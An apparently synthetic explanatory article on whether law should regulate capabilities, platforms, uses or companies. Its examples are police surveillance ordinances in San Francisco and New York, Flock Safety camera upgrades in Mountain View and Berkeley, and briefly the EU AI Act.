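# Regulating capabilities versus regulating the platforms they attach to

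## What is the difference between regulating a capability and regulating a platform?

Governments can regulate a capability, such as recognising a face, wherever it appears. They can instead regulate the platform, meaning the equipment or software that provides the capability, such as a city's camera network. They can also regulate how people use the system or the company that makes it. The choice matters most when a technology keeps changing after buyers install it. For example, software updates give police cameras new kinds of search, telephone companies sell new services over old lines, and retraining gives AI models abilities that earlier versions lacked.

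A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A phone that can read fingerprints has that capability even if its owner always types a code. A platform is an installed base of equipment, software or models to which someone can add new capabilities without replacing it. Examples include a camera network and a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. An upgrade is a change to a platform after someone approved or sold it. It can be new software, a changed setting, a new contract, a connection to other data or a further round of training. For example, a town upgrades its camera network by linking it to a database of driving-licence photographs, even though the cameras themselves don't change.

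### Four rules for one town

Suppose a town council votes to buy 100 cameras that read licence plates so that the police can find stolen cars. Two years later, a software update from the vendor lets officers type "a man in a red jacket" and get every matching clip from the past month. The cameras and the price have not changed. Whether the council gets a second vote depends on how the town wrote its rules.

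Any rule, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), can take the form of an "if" followed by a "then". The "if" is the trigger, the fact that makes the rule apply. The "then" is the duty, what the rule requires once it applies. Under a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" sign, the trigger is the presence of a dog and the duty is to take it away. Here are four rules the town might adopt, each with a different trigger:

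- By capability: the police may not have software that can search video for people by their appearance, unless the council has voted for it.
- By platform: the police may not add any function to the licence-plate cameras, unless the council has voted for it.
- By use: the police may search camera footage only to find stolen vehicles.
- By company: any vendor that spends more than $50 million a year on research must report to the council each year on the risks of everything it sells to the town.

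The capability rule covers the red-jacket search whether it arrives in an update, with a new purchase or in a free trial on a drone. The police break the rule by having the software, even if no officer uses it. But the rule doesn't cover capabilities its drafters failed to name. If next year's update adds an alert for cars that keep travelling together, the police can switch it on without asking anyone. The rule also makes the police wait for the council to meet before they can search for a lost child in a yellow coat.

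The platform rule also covers the travelling-together alert, because the council can vote on a function that nobody foresaw. But it doesn't cover a detective who copies the footage to a laptop and runs the red-jacket search there, since that adds nothing to the cameras, and it doesn't cover footage from shops and doorbells. The council may also have to vote on sharper night images unless the drafters can define what counts as a new function, which lawyers do in several different ways.

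The use rule bars an officer from searching for a protester in a red jacket or looking up a former partner's number plate. The number plate lookup is a misuse of the original function that neither of the previous rules would prevent. The use rule still permits a red-jacket search for a suspected car thief, though, and that search returns every passer-by who wore red. The rule also has no effect until somebody checks the search logs.

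The company rule covers everything a large vendor sells to the town, including products the council never thought to ask about. The vendor must therefore report on its parking-meter software, while a start-up with twenty employees can sell the identical search without filing a report. This is an entity-based rule, a type that has recently attracted interest as a way to govern AI developers.

### Two ways to be wrong

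All four rules can miss a harmful change or burden a harmless one. Lawyers call the first error under-inclusiveness and the second over-inclusiveness. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) describes them as too little and too much regulation.

Better drafting can shrink both errors but is unlikely to remove them. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even where it fits badly. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. A "No dogs allowed" sign, read literally, excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not apply to bears or pigs. One alternative is to drop the rule and let an official judge each case. Schauer contrasts an officer who must ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour with one whose only instruction is to "ensure safe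 driving". The second officer can let a harmless speeder go but can also misjudge, and Schauer argues that reducing the mistakes caused by rules tends to increase those made by officials, and vice versa. If the town simply told its police chief to use new search features responsibly, it would avoid a badly fitting rule but would depend entirely on the chief's judgement.

Schuett compared three ways to define which AI systems a law covers, based on how developers make them, what people use them for, and what they can do. Definitions based on capabilities were easy to state precisely and likely to outlast changes in technology, but they were over-inclusive. For example, industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, but they call for different regulation. Definitions based on applications were less over-inclusive, because regulators are often concerned about a particular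 application to begin with, but they were less durable because new applications keep appearing. All three approaches were under-inclusive.

### The trigger and the duty can concern different things

A platform can trigger a rule that covers only one capability, although the four rules for the town make it look as though a lawmaker must choose between regulating platforms and regulating capabilities. For example, the town could require police who run licence-plate cameras to ask the council before turning on any search for people by appearance. Running the cameras triggers this rule, but the duty to ask applies only to the search.

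The European Union's AI Act has something of this structure. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is put in a stricter class, models "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities. Regulators presume that it does if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That number describes the whole model rather than any particular skill, but it is used as a proxy for skill. Under *Recital 111*, part of the law's preamble, such thresholds should be strong predictors of what a model can do. The duties are tied to more specific risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the accompanying code of practice as requiring developers always to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Whether the EU regulates AI platforms or AI capabilities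 therefore depends on whether one means how the Act classifies models or what it requires of their developers.

The target of a rule also affects when an authority can act. The council can examine the red-jacket software before anyone switches it on, but it can examine an officer's search only after the officer has made it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that a regulator can test an AI model for a capability before release, whereas rules about uses and outcomes apply only after misconduct or harm. Of the 127 prohibitions they sorted from places that host no leading AI developer, 90 targeted a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the use prohibitions were binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions.

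The right trigger for a regulation depends partly on what the lawmaker is worried about. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) matches several triggers to specific concerns. A threshold based on development cost avoids burdening small competitors. One based on a model's score at finding software flaws identifies models that could help with cyberattacks, and one based on the number of commercial users identifies models that many businesses depend on.

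### Why an installed base changes the problem

When a new capability is sold as a separate product, someone has to decide whether to buy it. Suppose the town's cameras cost $300,000 a year. That expense goes through the budget, and someone has to defend it. The red-jacket update adds nothing to the bill, so it may never appear on an agenda.

The low price also changes the decision. Once the vendor has written the search, sending it to 100,000 cameras costs nearly the same as sending it to 100, and a police department that would never pay for a tool it needs twice a year will accept one for free. Cagle and Ozer, in *Policymaker Brief* (2024), a guide from the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, warn that agencies routinely try to expand their use of surveillance systems quietly, and that vendors encourage this by adding features and marketing new uses. They advise towns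 to list the permitted uses and prohibit all others. Useful improvements cost just as little to distribute, and a rule that freezes the platform would also delay those, such as a fix for plates that the cameras misread at night.

A capability is also harder to remove once it is in use. After six months, detectives have open cases that rely on the red-jacket search, and the vendor may not offer plate reading without it. Voting against the search now would take away a tool the police already use, rather than deny them a new one. With AI models the disruption could spread further, because every system built on a model inherits its capabilities, as Schwab and colleagues observe. Removing one might break products whose makers had no part in the debate.

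People also get used to small intrusions, and because privacy law often depends on what people expect, the legal standard falls with their expectations, according to *Privacy Nicks* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review. On that view, if a council waits five years to debate the cameras, residents will have stopped noticing them.

### Function creep

Surveillance scholars use the term "function creep" for the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond those for which people accepted it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and for that reason open to dispute. The proper activity is the system's accepted job, which in the town's case was finding stolen cars. A transformative change is a change in kind, so adding another 100 plate readers would probably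 not qualify, but moving from tracking cars to tracking people would. The word "imperceptibly" separates creep from ordinary innovation. Koops argues that people worry partly about the change itself and partly because nobody acknowledged that it needed discussion. If the council had held a hearing on the red-jacket search and voted for it, the label would fit badly, even though the software would be the same.

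Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, that new uses are normal for such systems rather than a departure from their purpose, because their designers build them to be repurposed. In one of the essay's examples, an employer can use a system that controls workers' access to company grounds to record attendance or check for face masks. Kornweitz is also sceptical of purpose limitation, the EU data protection principle that nobody may process personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it, because it is often unclear what counts as incompatible, and police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to get round it. If Kornweitz is right, the town should have expected something like the red-jacket search when it bought cameras that store video.

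A system can also become more intrusive while its official purpose stays the same. Markus Naarttijärvi, who studied Swedish legislative papers from 1945 to 2013, gives an example in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), an essay on Verfassungsblog. In the 1960s, Swedish surveillance of telephone metadata meant recording the numbers someone called from a landline. Mobile phones turned metadata into a minute-by-minute record of where a person goes, but lawmakers kept repeating, almost word for word, the old assessment that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of calls. Naarttijärvi distinguishes this from the loosening of safeguards, where a surveillance power keeps its purpose but the limits on it weaken, often through technical amendments that draw little public attention.

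### Technology-neutral law

Legislators who expect technology to change often try to write technology-neutral law, which describes general characteristics and avoids naming devices. The town might regulate "equipment that records the movements of vehicles" instead of "licence-plate cameras". Neutral wording does not settle what a rule should attach to, since a drafter can describe a capability, a platform or a use in general terms. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, also found that advocates of technology neutrality use the term in several divergent senses. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, notes that abstract wording lasts longer but concrete wording makes it clearer what the law requires, and suggests mixing the two and reviewing the mixture periodically. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, examined four decades of copyright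 law with technology-neutral default rules and judged the approach often self-defeating. Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, thinks neutral drafting may treat existing technologies properly but fails as technology changes, and would put the effort into institutions that can keep adjusting the law. Birnhack, in *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, argues that even a law that names no technology is based on one its drafters had in mind, which becomes apparent only when something new comes along. The town's phrase names no product, but its drafters were picturing cars, so it would not cover equipment that tracks the man in the red jacket, who is on foot.

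## What happens when cities approve police surveillance tools one by one?

Several US cities have laws that would give the town's council a second vote on the red-jacket search. These laws require police to describe each surveillance tool publicly, and in some cities elected officials must approve a tool before police can use it. Official auditors examined the versions passed in San Francisco and New York. They found that San Francisco's reviews had fallen years behind, and that New York police had introduced five new tools in one year without putting any of them through the full process.

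### How the approval process works

The American Civil Liberties Union publishes a template for such laws, *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024). If the town had adopted it before buying its 100 plate readers, the police chief would have needed the council's approval to apply for a grant, invite bids or accept a free trial. The bill covers tools that the police borrow or receive as gifts as well as those they buy.

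To get that approval, the police would have written two documents. A surveillance impact report explains how the cameras work, where they will go, what they cost, how they could harm civil liberties and what the police will do to prevent that. A surveillance use policy lists the "specific capabilities and uses" the police want approved, the uses that are forbidden, how long the police may keep data and which agencies may see it. The police must publish both at least 21 days before a public hearing. The council can then approve the cameras only if it finds that their benefits outweigh their costs, that the plan protects civil rights and that no community will bear a disproportionate share of the harm.

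The police must also report every year on how they used the cameras, who received the data, what people complained about and the total cost. If the cameras no longer meet the standard for approval, the council must end their use or demand changes to the policy.

The red-jacket search falls under a clause about upgrades, which requires the police to get fresh approval before they use existing technology "for a purpose or in a manner not previously approved". If the use policy allowed the cameras only to read plates and compare them with a list of stolen cars, searching footage by clothing would be a new manner of use. The chief would have to go back to the council even though the town had bought nothing. The bill therefore combines several rules from the previous section. Having a surveillance tool triggers the duty to seek approval, and the resulting policy limits both capabilities and uses.

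A lot depends on how the police word that policy. If the council had approved wording that let the police "search recorded video for evidence of crime," they could argue that they already had approval for the red-jacket search.

Somebody also has to notice the change, and the council usually doesn't know when the police receive an update. The bill encourages outsiders to look for violations by letting anyone sue over one and recover their legal fees if they win. It also bars city agencies from using evidence from unapproved surveillance and sets a fine of up to $2,500 per violation for anyone who knowingly breaks the law.

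Finally, the bill gives the police 120 days after the law takes effect to request approval for tools they already have. If the council has not approved a tool within 180 days of receiving the request, the police must stop using it until the council does.

### San Francisco's backlog

San Francisco's ordinance, passed in June 2019, resembles the model bill, with the Board of Supervisors in the role of the council. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, city departments need the Board's approval to use a surveillance tool for a purpose, in a manner or in a location that no approved policy mentions.

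Departments had until August 2019 to list the surveillance technology they already used, and until late December to propose a policy for each item. The Board adopted its first policy in July 2021 and had adopted 53 by August 2024. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*, an audit published by the San Francisco Controller's Office in October 2025, found that 31 technologies the city was using when the law passed still had no approved policy. The police had 22 of them, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots.

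The backlog lasted partly because San Francisco left out the model bill's cut-off. A department can keep using an old tool until the Board approves or rejects a policy for it, and the Board cannot vote on a policy it hasn't received. Departments could therefore miss the December 2019 deadline and keep using their tools. The city also gave the work to its Committee on Information Technology without extra money, and the committee assigned one full-time employee. San Jose, which runs a similar programme, had four full-time employees and one part-time. The committee also blamed the pandemic and departments' uneven capacity to write the documents.

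That one employee had to divide their time among tools that differed enormously in importance. The auditors' example is a people counter, which anonymously counts visitors entering a park. It needs the same paperwork, hearing and vote as a drone with face recognition. Time spent on the people counter leaves staff with less time for the police robots. San Jose avoids this by sending only high-risk uses to its council, and the auditors urged San Francisco to consider something similar.

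The Board of Supervisors disagreed. It replied that treating every surveillance technology as risky promotes "equity and consistency across departments", and that the committee's staff already adjusted their work to the risk in practice. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested. They plan to look again because the Board amended the law in December 2024, after the period they had studied. The Board's position has some merit, because somebody has to decide which tools are low-risk, and an upgrade can make that decision out of date. For instance, new software might let a camera-based people counter recognise the people it counts.

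San Francisco did not review all surveillance tools equally. The District Attorney and the Sheriff can exempt a tool by certifying that the approval process would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions. The District Attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the Sheriff 22. As a result, the Sheriff can track people by GPS without a policy, while the probation departments need one to do the same. The auditors concluded that the city may be wasting effort on harmless tools while some of the riskiest get no review.

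The yearly reports were also weak, although the departments had filed them on time for all twelve technologies the auditors sampled. The Fire Department's report on its drones stated only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The police report on the city's gunshot detectors gave the number of alerts but no measure of their accuracy. San Jose's report for 2023 on its own detectors classified 172 of 270 alerts as real gunshots and 51 as false alarms. A council could use those figures to decide whether to keep the system. Since December 2024, San Francisco's departments have had to file only one combined report every two years, covering all their technologies.

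### Proposition E

Until March 2024, when San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, the city's police generally needed an approved policy before they could use a new surveillance tool. Now they can use a new tool for a year before submitting a policy, and can keep using it after that unless the Board of Supervisors passes an ordinance rejecting the policy, according to the legal text in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E*.

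As a result, police can now keep a new tool if the Board does nothing, whereas before 2024 they could not use it without the Board's approval. Detectives may also have relied on the tool for a year by the time the Board votes, which would make it as hard to remove as the town's red-jacket search.

The measure also removed drones and fixed cameras that film public streets from the surveillance ordinance. The chief of police can now install a camera after holding a community meeting and finding that it is likely to improve safety. Previously the Police Commission, a civilian body, had to find that the location had substantial crime and that the community strongly supported the camera. The police can use drones in car chases and in active criminal investigations. Some limits remain. For example, the police can't keep public footage for more than 30 days unless a senior officer decides that an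 open investigation needs it. The Board currently needs eight of its eleven votes to amend the measure's chapters on cameras and drones, but from January 2027 a simple majority will be enough.

The Controller's auditors thought these exemptions undermined the ordinance's purpose. They also called the ordinance burdensome and reported that several of its steps duplicated the Board's normal procedure for passing laws. These two findings may be connected, because a city that requires the same paperwork for every tool gives its police a good argument for being excused from it. Proposition E excused them for drones as well as for ordinary cameras.

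### Five new tools in New York

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires disclosure but not approval. It does not limit which tools the police can use, as City & State New York's *Inspector general* explains, and the police don't have to follow the public's suggestions. They must publish an impact and use policy that describes a tool's capabilities, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data, who else can see it and any known effects on health and safety.

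The original Act left the police with three possible routes for a tool:

- If the tool was a new surveillance technology, they had to publish a draft policy at least 90 days before using it and give the public 45 days to comment.
- If it was an enhancement of an existing technology, or a new use of one, they had to publish an addendum to the old policy, with no public comment.
- If an existing policy already covered it, they had to do nothing.

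The Act had no criteria for telling an enhancement from a new technology, and the police department was the first to decide which one a tool was. The department therefore had a reason to prefer the later items on this list, which were faster and drew less attention.

In 2023 the New York City Police Department introduced five tools without writing a new policy for any of them. It published addenda to existing policies for four and nothing for the fifth, a four-legged robot called Digidog. The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, complained to the inspector general for the police, an independent official in the city's Department of Investigation. The inspector general published its findings in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024).

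| Tool | What it does | Existing policy the police relied on | Inspector general's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digidog | Walks into dangerous places carrying cameras and other sensors | Situational awareness cameras | Needed its own policy |
| K5 | Patrols a subway station on wheels, recording video | Situational awareness cameras; thermal cameras | Addendum was the right route, but omitted safety risks |
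| StarChase | Fires a GPS tracker onto a fleeing car | GPS tracking devices | Addendum was the right route, but omitted rules for use, safety risks and types of data shared |
| IDEMIA app | Reads fingerprints with a phone's camera | Fingerprint scanners; portable electronic devices | Addendum was the right route, but gave too little on data retention and access |
| Augmented reality app | Shows police records about the place where an officer points a phone | Portable electronic devices | Addendum was the right route, but gave too little on data retention and access |

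The department argued that the tools were "enhancements" of technologies that its policies covered. It told the City Council in December 2023 that one surveillance technology can come in many models, and that the Act does not require a separate policy for each type of hardware. This is reasonable up to a point, because if every model needed its own policy, the police would have to wait 90 days to replace one brand of body camera with another. The inspector general agreed that new hardware needs no new policy if an existing policy describes everything it can do.

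StarChase shows how hard it can be to apply that principle. Once the tracker is stuck to a car, it does exactly what the department's other GPS trackers do, so the inspector general classed it as a new use of an old technology. But the police need a search warrant for their other trackers and not for StarChase, so the same capability now has looser legal limits. Because the police used an addendum, the public had no formal opportunity to comment.

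The addendum was also inaccurate, because it described a looser rule to the public than the one officers had to follow. The published policy let officers use StarChase without a warrant in urgent circumstances if they had probable cause to link the car or someone in it to any crime. A later internal order limited it to nine listed situations, such as robbery, burglary and stolen vehicles.

Digidog was the case on which the inspector general and the police disagreed. The police leased a basic version for a trial in 2021, which the mayor ended after a public backlash. Their 2021 policy on situational awareness cameras, which officers use to see inside dangerous places before entering, described Digidog as a camera that could transmit video and sound and let officers talk to people nearby. In 2023 the department bought two robots of a more advanced model, each with thermal cameras and an arm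 that could open doors and drag objects weighing 25 kilograms. It also bought a laser scanner that makes 3D models of a robot's surroundings and a sensor that detects hazardous gases. The policy mentioned none of these in connection with Digidog.

The police argued that they did not need even an addendum because the policy already named the robot. The inspector general answered that Digidog is a robot that carries cameras, with capabilities well beyond those in the policy, and that it should have had its own policy from the start. More generally, the inspector general proposed that the police group tools in one policy only if they are "substantially similar in capability and manner of use" and the policy names each of them.

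No one has to lie to avoid review this way. If a policy describes a category as broad as cameras for looking into dangerous places, almost anything that carries a camera will fit, and the police can add an arm or a laser scanner without leaving the category.

New York was slow to correct this. The inspector general criticised the grouping of tools in November 2022, but the police department initially rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations. In 2024 it accepted five of seven new ones, including a separate policy for Digidog. Michael Gerber, a deputy police commissioner, repeated the promise at a council hearing in February 2025 but warned that splitting up the other policies would take time, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance with POST Act and IUP grouping practices* (2025). The Digidog policy had still not appeared by April, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's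 *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2025). The same report summarised an audit of the department's drones, whose policy did not describe all their capabilities.

In May 2025 the City Council amended the Act to require a policy for each new and "distinct" technology. The police revised all their policies in February 2026, and Digidog now comes under one called "Remote Controlled Robots: Tactical", according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). The police had first used the robot about five years earlier. The change log in the NYPD's *Digital Cameras* (2026), another of the revised policies, lists expanded sections on how long the police keep data and which outside bodies can receive it. By April 2026, the inspector general considered five of the seven recommendations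 from the Digidog report fully implemented.

### Is the review too slow or the enforcement too weak?

Supporters of the police argue that these laws delay useful tools and keep officers at their desks. Proposition E sets a goal that patrol officers spend no more than 20% of their time on administrative tasks, and tells the department to use technology as much as possible to fight crime. In New York, a delay could have kept officers from using StarChase one Saturday night in April 2023, when they tagged a stolen car, followed it into the Bronx and made an arrest. According to the police, the tracker reduced the need for a dangerous chase. If the department had treated StarChase as a new technology, it would have had to wait at least 90 days, but the officers used it before the department had published even the addendum.

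Emergency exceptions address only part of this complaint. In San Francisco, a department can use an unapproved tool when someone faces imminent death or serious injury, which would not usually cover a stolen car. The department must stop using the tool within seven days and report to the Board within 60. When the auditors checked, the police had posted six such reports, two of them late.

However, the delay affects new tools, and most of the failures in San Francisco concerned old ones. The police kept using all 22 of their unreviewed technologies, so the backlog did not hinder them, but the public lost its chance to comment. Some of the delay came from causes the city could fix without exempting anyone, such as understaffing and duplicated steps. The Board removed several of those steps in December 2024.

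Advocates for stricter oversight blame weak enforcement. San Francisco had no office responsible for checking whether departments obeyed the ordinance, and departments investigated complaints against themselves. In June 2023 Secure Justice, a privacy advocacy group, wrote to the police that they had missed the deadline for submitting policies. The law gave the city 30 days to fix the violation. Secure Justice began legal action in July 2024, five years after the law passed. The Legal Aid Society's *POST Act Letter to OIG 2023* (2023) describes a more basic obstacle in New York, where the inspector general had already warned that it was impossible to check whether the police were following their own policies without more information about what the tools could do.

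Weak enforcement explains San Francisco's backlog well. The model bill would have made the police stop using any tool that the Board had not approved in time, which would have given them a strong reason to finish the paperwork. But with one employee handling every department's documents, the police might have lost their GPS trackers because of a queue, without anyone having judged the trackers harmful. A cut-off would need enough staff to process the documents on time.

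Enforcement explains less of what happened in New York. The inspector general agreed with the police about which route to use for four of the five tools, and the argument over Digidog depended on a distinction that the Act had never defined. The department promised a separate policy before the Council changed the law, but published one only afterwards. Clearer wording would probably have helped as much as stronger enforcement.

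The police now also send the inspector general an update twice a year on technology they have acquired. The updates covered by the April 2026 report listed no new acquisitions. The department may have bought nothing new, but a list of acquisitions could also miss a feature that a vendor adds to cameras the police already own.

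## What happens when an approved camera network keeps gaining features?

Flock Safety sells police departments cameras that read licence plates. It now also sells drones, live video, a product called Nova that combines police data, and software that finds people by their clothes. Cities that had approved only the plate readers had to work out what else they had agreed to. In Mountain View, California, more than 250 agencies searched the city's camera data without permission for over a year before the police noticed. In Berkeley, a civilian board objected that the city was reviewing four Flock programmes separately, although they would run as one system.

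### What Flock added to its plate readers

A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing car and records its plate, make and colour, and the system checks the plate against a list of cars the police want to find. The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU (2026), puts the number of Flock readers in the United States at more than 120,000. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* describes a steady expansion beyond plate reading since the company's founding in 2017. Recent additions include:

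- By August 2024, officers could search other agencies' cameras across their state or the whole country, if the settings on those cameras allowed it.
- In October 2024 Flock bought a company called Aerodome, and it launched several police drones the next year, according to My Privacy Blog.
- In February 2025 Flock Safety (2025) announced FreeForm, which lets officers search for vehicles in plain language, such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe". It launched Nova at the same time. Nova joins Flock's camera data to police dispatch logs, police records and open sources, as Stirm Group describes it.
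- In June 2025 Flock Safety (2025) told customers that their plate readers could become video cameras. The ACLU of Maine expected police to be able to request live feeds or 15-second clips of passing cars.
- In August 2025 Flock added a tool for searching records and images in everyday language, which privacy advocates called "abominable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).
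- In October 2025 Flock and Amazon announced that owners of Ring home cameras could share footage with the police. The companies later cancelled the plan after public criticism, according to Wikipedia, but Flock also offers police a way to connect other private cameras.

The video upgrade let a police department film the street with a device it had bought to photograph number plates, without installing a new pole or camera.

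FreeForm changed as well. It searched for vehicles when it launched, but the sample searches on Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* now include "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". This is almost exactly the red-jacket search that the hypothetical town never voted on, and it works without face recognition. Flock wrote a content policy to prevent "subjective and invasive searches", but can revise it without asking any council.

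### Mountain View's hidden settings

Mountain View's council approved a pilot of 24 license plate readers in May 2024 and allowed the city manager to add more. California law barred the police from sharing the data with agencies outside the state. The city's own policy also required other California agencies to get police approval before searching the data, and about 75 had received it.

Mountain View's first license plate camera went live on 14 August 2024 with a setting that opened it to searches from anywhere in the country. Offices of the federal firearms agency and two Air Force bases were among those that searched it before someone turned the setting off that November. Another setting, which opened the cameras to police throughout California, was active on 29 of the city's 30 cameras until the police switched it off on 5 January 2026, according to the City of Mountain View's *City statement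 on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026).

The Mountain View Voice (2026), a local newspaper, counted about 600,000 searches by more than 250 unapproved agencies between December 2024 and December 2025. That is roughly 1,500 a day, so most were probably statewide searches that happened to include Mountain View. The public can't tell what the officers were looking for, because the police blacked out the reasons before releasing the records.

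The city blamed Flock for turning the settings on, but a Flock spokeswoman said that the settings "are always under the control of the agency" (Palo Alto Daily Post, *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras*, 2026). The Mountain View Voice (2026) reported that police told the council an administrator could change the settings with a "single click" but that Flock had never mentioned them in meetings or training. Flock could not determine who had turned them on because its system did not log such changes when the cameras went up.

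The police had been auditing the cameras, but they mostly checked their own officers' searches. Their spot checks on outside agencies found nothing wrong. They discovered the settings during a deeper audit, which they did partly because the newspaper had asked for the search records.

Mountain View's police chief, Mike Canfield, turned off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026. In *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026), he apologised for giving residents assurances that did not match "the Flock system's actual practice". The council voted unanimously on 24 February to end the contract (City of Mountain View, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*, 2026).

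Redwood City had the same problem as Mountain View. Misconfigured settings let unauthorised agencies and Flock employees search the police database at least 99 times in two years (de Moraes, 2026, *Redwood City Police admit to improper street camera data sharing*).

### A contract that allows upgrades

Early in 2026 the police in Berkeley, which already had 52 Flock plate readers, asked for a larger Flock package with 16 video cameras, drones, feeds from privately owned security cameras, and Nova. The Piedmont Exedra put the cost at around $2 million.

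Berkeley's Police Accountability Board, a civilian body that advises the city council, received the proposed master agreement with Flock less than 27 hours before its March meeting. In *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026), the board objected, among other things, to section 2.4, which allowed Flock to make, without the city's consent, any platform upgrade it thought necessary to stay competitive.

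That clause could undercut a surveillance ordinance. Berkeley's ordinance, like San Francisco's, puts its duties on city staff. If the vendor adds a tool the police didn't request, the police may not know they have anything to report.

The clause is a doubtful explanation for the settings in Mountain View, though the board blamed it for those too. The settings were active from the day the first camera went live, and nobody has established who switched them on, so they may not have come from an upgrade. The clause better explains a change like FreeForm's move from cars to people.

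Other terms would have made it hard for Berkeley to respond to an unwelcome change:

- Flock's liability was limited to a year's fees, or about $65,000 to $80,000 per programme, even if a wrong setting gave federal agencies access.
- The city could leave early only if Flock committed a "material breach", which the agreement did not define, and failed to repair it within 30 days. Flock could leave if a scandal in Berkeley might harm its reputation.
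- If another company bought Flock, the agreement and the city's data could pass to the buyer without the city's consent.

The agreement did confirm that the city owned its data and that Flock could not sell it without permission.

Contracts can also protect a city, because they bind the vendor directly. The board asked for nine changes, including a right to end the contract on reasonable notice, fines larger than the cost of compliance, and a requirement that Flock get the city's written consent before activating any feature that affects access to data. Police departments can win such changes. According to the ACLU of North Dakota, Flock's standard terms apply unless a department demands different ones, as the Boston police did. A city still needs evidence to enforce a better contract. Mountain View's police chief thought Flock had failed to meet its contract, but without logs the city could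 not prove who had changed the settings.

### Four programmes, eleven combinations

Berkeley had evaluated its plate readers, fixed cameras, private video feeds and drones one at a time. The board pointed out that a single platform combining them could, from one screen, identify a car by its plate, pull up footage from the cameras around it and send a drone to follow it. None of the tools could do all of this alone. The board knew of no assessment of the combined system.

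A plate reader shows that a car passed one junction, and a drone can follow a car that an officer has already found. If a plate match can launch a drone, the police can follow a car that no officer has seen.

Four programmes can be combined in 11 ways: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four together. In general, n programmes have 2^n − n − 1 combinations of two or more. If Berkeley had added Nova as a fifth, the total would have risen to 26. The police would have had to write one more report, but no report would have covered the 15 new combinations.

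A city needs someone to assess all the features running together. That one assessment would cover most of what the smaller groups of features can do, so the city doesn't need 26 separate reviews. A supplement the City of Berkeley (2026) published for the council's March meeting suggested another remedy, a single policy on the combined use of plate readers, cameras, private feeds and drones, whichever vendor supplied them.

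Berkeley's police argued that one system would keep data safer and give the city more control than several systems pieced together, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026). The board agreed that a single vendor would probably bring operational benefits, but warned that an outage or security failure at Flock could then affect every programme at once.

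### What Berkeley's council decided

On 7 May 2026, after hearing 156 speakers, the council voted eight to one against going ahead with the master agreement. It voted five to four to extend the plate readers for 12 months, at a cost of up to $200,000, and to tell the city manager to seek bids for each component and "for their integration" (Berkeley City Council, *Annotated Agenda*, 2026). Flock would therefore have to compete to supply the drones and cameras, and bidders would have to address how the parts fit together.

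The council also asked staff to explore a penalty of $290,000 per violation, about four times the limit on Flock's liability that the board had criticised. It ordered a report on how well the plate readers work, due at least 30 days before the extension ends. It referred the private video feeds and the investigative software to a committee, with a due date of 22 October (City of Berkeley, 2026).

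Councilmember Igor Tregub, who voted against the extension, said the bidding would allow an assessment of "the surveillance system as a whole". The board had asked for such an assessment, but the council's motion did not expressly order one.

### The case for the cameras and for Nova

Police and city officials cite figures to support the plate readers. Mountain View's chief said they had helped in 194 burglary cases and in identifying or arresting 41 suspects. A Berkeley councilmember said they had helped in more than 161 cases and contributed to 83 arrests. San Diego's police reported more than 400 arrests and a fall of over 20% in vehicle theft from 2023 to 2024, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use*.

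These figures show that officers use the cameras, but not how many of the cases they would have solved without them or how much of the fall in vehicle theft would have happened anyway. Richmond's council wanted better evidence and in September 2026 delayed approving its cameras while staff compiled data (Umanzor 2026, *City council wants proof that license-plate readers solve crimes*).

The figures also concern plate readers and are of little use for assessing the features that Flock added later. Andy Mills, the police chief of Palm Springs, California, argued for one of those features, Nova, before his city council. He called it "an operating system, not additional surveillance" because it used the city's existing cameras and equipment along with criminal-justice and open-source data, according to The Palm Springs Post's *After assurances from city's police chief, council approves agreement*.

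Mills was right that Nova adds no cameras, but he also said that it would do in minutes work that normally took days. Police have to save a search that takes days for cases that justify the effort, but they can run one that takes minutes on almost anyone. Nova therefore adds a capability, even though it collects nothing new on the street.

Palm Springs bought 15 plate readers in 2023 and agreed in 2024 to put Flock cameras at 52 intersections. The council first listed Nova, at $280,000, among the routine agenda items, which usually pass without discussion. It then moved the item to open debate and approved it unanimously.

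### Flock's own changes

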